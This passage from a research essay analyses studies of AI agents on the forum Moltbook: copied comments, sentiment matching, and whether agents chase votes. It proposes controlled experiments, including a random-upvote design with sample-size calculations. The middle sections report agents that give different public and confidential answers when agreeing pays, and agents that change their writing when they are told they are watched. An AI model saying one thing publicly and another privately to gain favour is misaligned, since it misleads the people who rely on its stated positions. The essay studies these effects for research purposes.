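Some comments on Moltbook were clearly not responses to the posts they appeared under. Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages were exact copies of other messages, and a comment pasted under hundreds of posts can't be a response to each of them. Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of comments as greetings, promotion or stock phrases with little content.

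The best-known figure is less clear. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to classify how comments relate to posts, and it found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases. In another 34.2%, one text supported the other. But a reply can depend on a post without arguing for or against it, as with the question "Which version are you running?"

The paper also measures shared vocabulary, by dividing the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. It gives the average overlap as 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another. Both are low, but short replies can score low even when they share many of their words with the post. If a post has 120 different words and a comment has 30, ten of which also occur in the post, the overlap is 10/140, or about 7%, even though a third of the comment's words appear in the post.

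A better test is whether replies would look any different if they were answers to something else. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, did this for tone. They used a program to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments, written up to 6 May, as negative, neutral or positive, then compared each reply's label with that of the post or comment it answered. For the last row of the table, they shuffled the labels among the replies to see what chance alone would give.

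| Tone of the text answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Negative, with reply labels shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

Replies on Moltbook tend to match the tone of the text they answer. Negative texts drew about 50% more negative replies than chance would give, and positive texts drew far more positive ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that replies there depend on what they answer. It doesn't prove that agents pick up a mood, because a reply may count as negative just for naming a software fault.

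Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude instead that agents neutralise negativity, because more than half of the replies to negative texts were neutral. But the shuffled replies were neutral just as often, because neutral is the usual tone of a comment on Moltbook. Negative texts did change the balance between negative and positive replies. The study has no human data of its own and relies on earlier literature for the claim that negativity spreads more among people, so it can't show whether tone spreads less among agents.

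It did find that negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. An agent that wanted comments would therefore have had a reason to post negatively, yet only 8% of posts were negative. It seems unlikely, then, that the forum was full of agents that had learned to seek comments, though this is little evidence about whether they sought votes.

### Does commenting change what an agent writes later?

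Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting influence in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. Whenever an agent commented on someone's post, they took the 20 posts that the agent had written before the comment and the 20 it wrote afterwards. They then calculated:

Δ = S(after) − S(before)

S is the average cosine similarity between the agent's posts and the post it commented on. A positive Δ means the agent's writing became more similar to that post.

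Two texts may also grow more alike because the whole forum is discussing the same news. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the calculation for a sample of the comments, replacing the post the agent had commented on with a random one from the same day that it had not. The real and random results largely overlapped, and both centred on zero. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it. The net progress test also showed no pull towards an agent's own successes.

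The test would catch a lasting change of subject but could easily miss a brief one. If an agent's posts normally have a similarity of 0.2 to the post it commented on, and one of its next 20 posts takes up that post's subject with a similarity of 0.7, the average rises by only 0.025. The test also ignores comments, where most of a conversation takes place. An agent could concede a point in its next reply and then go back to posting about its usual subject, as people often do.

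Agents keep little of what they read from one visit to the next, but Dube and colleagues found signs that they pay attention to what others write within a thread. Replies to a comment had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to that comment and 0.29 to the post at the top of the thread. These figures have no baseline from randomly paired replies and comments, so some of the difference may arise because comments resemble each other more than they resemble posts.

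### Why a lack of conversation is not evidence of vote-chasing

An agent that ignores replies to its posts may just be following a checklist that doesn't include replying. Most of the agents that ignored replies in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data were posting before Moltbook's checklist put activity on an agent's own posts first. Ignoring replies is also not an obvious way to win votes.

An agent skilled at winning upvotes might reply often, because replies keep a thread active and a commenter who gets a friendly answer may come back and upvote the next post. Such an agent would score well on all the measures of return and reciprocity, as would one that follows an instruction to answer everybody. Dube and colleagues quote directions in the checklist to "leave thoughtful comments" and to put engagement ahead of writing new posts.

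How persistently an agent replies also varies with its underlying model. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) followed several models through four turns of an exchange set on Moltbook. A Claude model engaged about 60% of the time at the start and 58% at the end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B fell from 58% to 41%, while Llama 3.1 8B engaged almost every time throughout. When one agent keeps a conversation going and another drops it, the only reason may be that their owners chose different models.

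Telling conversation from the pursuit of exposure requires an experiment that changes one possible cause of the behaviour and leaves the others alone. Better measures of conversation won't separate the two, because the same behaviour can have several causes.

### Five experiments and what they would show

The experiments need to separate four explanations: the agent changes what it writes in response to its own scores (optimisation), it imitates training text or other posts, the feed selects which posts are seen, or the agent follows instructions.

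The most direct test is to give agents' posts upvotes at random, as researchers have done with human users. Random votes don't depend on a post's content, so they can separate the effect of the score from that of the content, which the before-and-after comparison by Feng and colleagues could not do. The experiment should change only the score that the author sees, because a vote that also moves the post up the feed would affect other agents too. Running it on a private copy of the forum makes this possible and avoids experimenting on Moltbook's users without their consent.

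Researchers could also hide scores from some agents, using three groups. One would see posts in random order without scores, the second would see them ranked by votes but without scores, and the third would see both the ranking and the scores. The experiment by Usman and Williamson lacked the first group, but its results allow a rough estimate of the size needed. The effect of the ranked feed on similarity of wording had a standard deviation of about 0.016 across matched pairs of runs. If ranking alone accounts for half of the 0.0082 effect they found with smaller models, an experiment would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They ran 112 pairs, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

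A third approach is to change which posts score well partway through the test. For two weeks, posts about consciousness could earn high scores and technical notes low ones, and then the scores would switch. An agent that learns from its scores should move towards technical notes after a delay, while one that writes about consciousness because of its training should carry on as before.

Agents write differently for an audience even when there are no votes, which complicates comparing their public replies with private ones. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript. The prompts set no goal and offered no score. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that its partner would see and another that it was told would stay confidential. The two answers took different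 sides about 3% of the time in ordinary conditions, and about 40% of the time when the agent stood to gain by agreeing with its partner or lose by disagreeing. The latter figure ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Merely mentioning an audience can also change an agent's style. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among GPT-5.2 agents. The agents wrote their longest messages when the prompt said that university researchers were the audience but were not monitoring them. A test for vote-seeking therefore needs private replies, public replies with voting, and public replies without voting. Only a difference between the two public groups can be attributed to votes.

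The last experiment puts exposure in conflict with the agent's task. For example, an agent could be asked to summarise a report that gives a figure of 12% on a forum where exaggerated figures earn more votes. Or it could choose between answering a neglected technical question and joining a busy thread. The researchers would need to vary the order of the threads, since agents may pick whichever comes first. They should also measure the agent's choices before any votes arrive, because a model can make errors or prefer busy threads without having learned to do so from votes.

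| Experiment | Optimisation predicts | Imitation predicts | Selection predicts | Obedience predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random upvotes, with the feed unchanged | Later posts resemble those that got votes | Votes make no difference | Votes make no difference to writing | A response only if the agent was told to earn karma |
| Scores hidden from some agents | Only agents that see scores move towards what scores well | Agents with the same feed write alike | Writing stays the same, but a ranked first page is skewed | Agents follow their instructions from the first post |
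| Votes reward the opposite | Writing follows the switch | No change, unless the feed changes too | The first page changes but the authors don't | Agents told to earn karma follow the switch, while those told to be dramatic stay dramatic |
| Public and private replies | Public replies with votes grow different from public replies without them | Public and private replies may differ, with or without votes | No difference in writing | Differences match the instructions |
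| Exposure against accuracy or helpfulness | Errors or neglected questions increase as votes arrive | Their rate does not depend on votes | Their rate is steady, but errors get more readers | They appear at once if the agent was told to win votes |

Researchers have to check their own instructions in each experiment for a hidden goal. The prompt in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the agent as a user who "tries to maximize engagement" and then has it decide whether to share a post. That suits a study of how sharing spreads through a network, where the agents need some reason to share. But if these agents shared popular posts, that would not show that they had come to want engagement by themselves.

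### One experiment in full

The random-upvote experiment can be very precise with agents because researchers can return an agent to exactly the same point and change only one thing, which is impossible with people.

The researchers would start with a varied sample of personas. For each persona, they would prepare a history of ten posts in its style, five about consciousness and five about technical subjects, in random order. They would then make two copies of the agent. One copy would see high scores on the consciousness posts and low scores on the technical ones. The other would see the same posts in the same order with the scores swapped. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) similarly uses copies of a persona to find out how an account's stated age or gender affects what a platform recommends.

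Each copy then writes one new post. Its instructions say to post about anything it likes and do not mention votes. The researchers reset it and repeat this until each copy has written 20 posts, every one from the same starting point. For each persona, they calculate:

D = C(high) − C(low)

C(high) is the share of new posts about consciousness when such posts had high scores in the history, and C(low) is the share when they had low scores. If the agent responds to its scores, the difference D = C(high) − C(low) should be above zero on average. If it only imitates the old posts, D should be zero, because both copies read the same ones. D should also be zero if the agent only follows its instructions, because these are identical for both copies. Selection should not produce a difference either, because there is no feed.

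The number of personas needed depends on how much D varies between them:

Var(D) = τ² + 2p(1 − p) / m

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × Var(D) / d²

τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across personas, p is the usual share of posts about consciousness, and m is the number of posts per copy. n is the number of personas, and d is the smallest average effect worth detecting. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of size d.

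Suppose d is 0.05, meaning that swapping the scores changes the share of posts about consciousness by five percentage points. Let p be 0.5, the least favourable value, and m be 20. No study gives a value for τ, so assume 0.1, which would put most personas within 20 percentage points of the average effect. Then Var(D) = 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035, and n = 10.5 × 0.035 / 0.0025 = 147 personas, who would write 5,880 posts in total.

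That number is manageable, since the 13 agents in Wilson and colleagues' study completed about 5,200 sessions in a week. But more posts from the same personas can't replace a larger sample of personas. Because personas differ in how they respond, the experiment would need 42 of them even with unlimited posts per copy. If τ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would need 273. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 590. Researchers should therefore estimate τ in a small pilot before choosing the number of personas.

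The calculation also assumes that the personas are a fair sample of the agents in question, and that one post doesn't influence the next, which the resets ensure. The result would apply only to the models tested.

Finding no effect means little if the agents never read the scores. In the pilot for *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), none of 36 agents read a message meant to influence them, because the notice arrived after they had decided to submit their work. The researchers changed the software to send the notice earlier. The upvote experiment should include the scores in the text that the model receives and use the logs to confirm this. A further check would be to repeat the experiment with agents instructed to earn karma. If even those agents ignored the scores, the scores were probably too hard to notice or understand.

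Someone who doesn't know which scores the agent saw also has to decide which posts are about consciousness. A language model could do most of this labelling, but people should check a sample. When Usman and Williamson had two models judge the positions that agents took on misinformation, the two models agreed on only 43.6% of the labels and disagreed about the direction of the effect.

If D were above zero, the agents might be trying to win votes, or they might treat a highly rated post as a better example to copy. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could replace the old posts with a short list of subjects and their average scores, so the agents would have no posts to copy. They could also tell some agents that the scores were random, much as Oda and colleagues told some Reddit users that their awards came from a lottery. If those agents still followed the scores, they would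 not be using them to work out what readers like.

The resets rule out any learning that takes weeks. A second stage could let the two copies of each agent post for a month, with scores that continue to favour their assigned subjects. Memory would matter much more in this stage. Wilson and colleagues' agents kept one long session running between visits, and the software summarised older material when the session filled up. Such a summary could retain some trace of an old score, so the researchers would need to save the summaries as well as the posts.

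### Does written reasoning about karma count as evidence?

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. If an agent writes "this should get a lot of upvotes" and then posts something dramatic, that sentence does not prove that a desire for attention led to the post. The agent may have been told to earn karma, or it may be imitating the many human forum users in its training data who wrote about karma. The sentence might also have had no effect on the post.

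Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues faced the same problem with the confidential answers they collected. In some of these, the agent explained a public change of position by citing a risk to its career or its obligations to a sponsor. The researchers treat such answers as a second kind of output, written for a different audience, rather than as access to what the model believes. They measure the difference between the public and confidential outputs.

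An agent's written reasoning is better evidence when it predicts what the agent does in an experiment. In the upvote experiment, the researchers could ask each copy to reason before it posts. If the agents that mention votes are also the ones whose posts follow the swapped scores, the reasoning helps to identify which agents respond to the scores. If agents mention votes but their posts don't change, the talk of karma is probably only a habit of style. An agent could also follow its scores without mentioning them, so a lack of references to karma doesn't show that votes had no influence.

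Researchers can test whether a sentence about upvotes in a model's reasoning affects the post it writes. They would stop the model before it writes the post, replace the sentence with a neutral one of similar length, and let the model continue. They would do this many times, and just as often with the original sentence left in. If the posts are equally dramatic either way, the sentence about upvotes did not make them dramatic.
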